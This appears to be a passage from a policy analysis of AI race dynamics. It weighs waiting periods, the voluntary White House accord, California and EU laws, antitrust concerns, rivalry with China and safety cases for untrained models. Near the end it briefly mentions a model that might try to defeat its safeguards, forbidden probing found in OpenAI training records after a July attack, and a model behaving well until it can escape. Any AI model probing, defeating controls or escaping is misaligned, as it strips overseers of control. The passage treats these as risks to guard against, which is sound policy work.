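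OpenAI's last four Pro models came out seven to 12 weeks apart, so a wait of 60 to 90 days would last about a whole generation. At Gan's assumed rate of learning, 14 days of safety research would reduce the later hazard by about 4%, and 60 to 90 days by 16% to 22%. But researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait, so the rule would slow the feedback from each model to the next without stopping other progress.

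In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose waiting for clearer signs of danger before slowing automated AI research. They want the government to define in advance when that research becomes severely risky. Companies that reached that point would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that slowing the research would do more good than harm, so they recommend preparations that would be useful either way, such as giving the government better information about automated research.

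Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders think a speed limit is too weak, and have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. A permanent ban would rule out the critical try, while a waiting period would only postpone it.

### Rules that only inspect

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each agreed to four layers of oversight:

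- technical controls that monitor its models during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

The AI Responsibility Accord is one page long and depends on what the president called "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common auditor or testing method. The accord also sets no penalties and no limits on speed, so Gan concludes that it would not slow the racing laboratories he describes. Better audits could still reduce the danger by improving safety work.

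Inspection could do more if it let rivals see one another's progress, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The accord does not require companies to publish their audits, so a company that wanted to slow down would still not know whether its competitors were slowing down too.

Two laws already go beyond voluntary inspection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish their safety policies, describe their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report serious incidents. They must also send the state government summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which generally calls for an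 outside evaluation before release. OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May explaining how its practices fit the California law and the European code.

The European law comes closer to requiring evidence in advance, but it mainly governs models that a company puts on the market. The California law covers more of what happens inside a company, but it relies on disclosure and does not require developers to prove that their next model is safe.

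| Proposal or law | Whom it binds | What triggers it | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety cases | OpenAI, by its own choice | Continuing a frontier training run | OpenAI's own reviewers can hold the model back |
| OpenAI's capability thresholds | All frontier developers, if they adopt them | A model about to pass a threshold | OpenAI names no penalty |
| Amodei's September plan | Anthropic, for the evaluators; others if they or their governments agree | Evaluators have continuous access | Evaluators report it |
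| Amodei's November outline | Frontier developers, if Congress passes it | Training or internal use of an advanced model, or using a new one to build the next | The government could block an unsafe model |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nobody | Nothing | Nothing |
| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Training and use of capable models | No penalty |
| California's law | Large frontier developers | A new model or a serious incident, plus regular reports | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
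| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models sold in the EU | Passing a computing threshold, release or a serious incident | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; regulators can restrict or recall a model |

The fines are small compared with what a company could gain by breaking the rule. A $1 million penalty would hardly deter a company that expected to gain $1 billion by releasing a model a month early. The power to withdraw a model matters more, because withdrawal takes away the advantage the company gained by breaking the rule.

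A binding American law would be hard to pass. President Trump opposes one, and Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, notes that overriding his veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count 56 Democrats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House after the November election. Even if every Democrat voted to override, at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives would have to join them. Wiblin suggests adding popular measures to bills that Congress has to pass anyway. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster.

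### Would the rules protect today's leaders?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's plan would let the leading companies, which can afford large legal teams, write the rules and shut everyone else out. He also thinks Amodei pays too little attention to whether officials would use their power over AI well. The cost of compliance alone could favour big companies. An audit programme costing $50 million a year would take 0.1% of annual revenue at a company that brings in $50 billion, and 10% at one that brings in $500 million.

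Some race models suggest that fewer competitors would reduce the danger. In Gan's calculations, cutting the number of racing laboratories from three to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53%. But a rule that applies to all three lowers it to 6% while they keep competing, so a government that could limit speed would not need to exclude anyone. It could also apply the rules only above a high level of capability and pay for the tests itself. Fist and colleagues would reject any measure likely to concentrate power in a few companies.

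Competition law creates a related problem, because customers might see three companies that agreed to delay their products as a cartel. Amodei accepts that some agreements would need government support for this reason. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) is addressed to companies that want to cooperate on safety without breaking the law. Gan would treat shared safety standards and limits on research speed differently from agreements on prices or output. This distinction is reasonable, but a pact to slow research also delays better products. A public rule with outside supervision would be easier to defend than a private arrangement among the companies that profit from it.

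### Foreign rivals

Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also says that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A lead that short seriously limits any rule that covers only American companies. Gan's common rule adds 51 months to the race, which is far longer than the lead. If the rule can add only 12 months, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model is 47%, so much of the rule's benefit depends on foreign developers slowing down too.

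Each month of delay by American developers may shrink their lead over China by less than a month. Chinese developers learn partly from American models, so they might also advance more slowly if those models stopped improving. Export controls on chips could slow them further. Wiblin thinks China may already be stealing trained models, in which case better security would be worthwhile with or without a slowdown.

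An agreement with China would remove the limit, but each side would want to know the other was complying. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the two countries. If so, secrecy would be a major obstacle, since governments can hide a military project for longer than a company usually waits to release a product. Large data centres are hard to conceal, but an observer outside the building can't tell whether the computers are training a new model or serving customers. Fist and colleagues therefore want governments to fund technology that would let countries check each other's compliance without trusting each other.

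### A safety case for a system nobody has observed

The hardest objection to demanding evidence first is that the system does not exist yet. A developer can argue that a planned model will be too weak to cause a catastrophe, but this argument stops working as models improve. The developer then has to show that its safeguards would hold even if the model tried to defeat them, or that the model would not try. OpenAI expects new and complex behaviour at each level of capability to make such arguments harder to support.

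An imperfect review can still help. Suppose that 10 out of 100 planned training runs are dangerous, and that reviewers stop seven of those ten along with nine of the 90 safe ones. Then 84 runs go ahead, of which three, or 3.6%, are dangerous. But if the danger is new and the reviewers catch only one of the ten, while still stopping nine safe runs, then 90 runs go ahead and 10% of them are dangerous, the same proportion as without a review. The review would have delayed ten runs without helping anyone identify the dangerous ones.

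A long record of success can make this worse. In 2006 a British Nimrod, a military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been completed shortly before. An official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had treated it as paperwork and assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. They missed the danger that fuel could reach a hot pipe. AI developers could make the same mistake by assuming a new model is safe because earlier ones behaved well.

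OpenAI's guidelines avoid part of the problem because they apply to continuing a training run as well as starting one. A developer can stop partway, test the model and use the results to justify the next stretch of training. This is still trial and error, but with smaller steps and a written argument for each. Such testing might have exposed the forbidden probing that OpenAI found in its training records only after the July attack, but it would not expose a model that behaved well until it had a real chance to escape.

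A rule also has to specify what happens when nobody can write a convincing safety case. An oil platform operator in that position has to wait. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future, but it treats full safety cases as a goal, not yet a requirement. Until that changes, the company that wants to continue a training run also decides whether the evidence is good enough, knowing that a rival may be only weeks behind. An outside regulator would have less reason to accept a weak case, but it would need staff who could recognise one.
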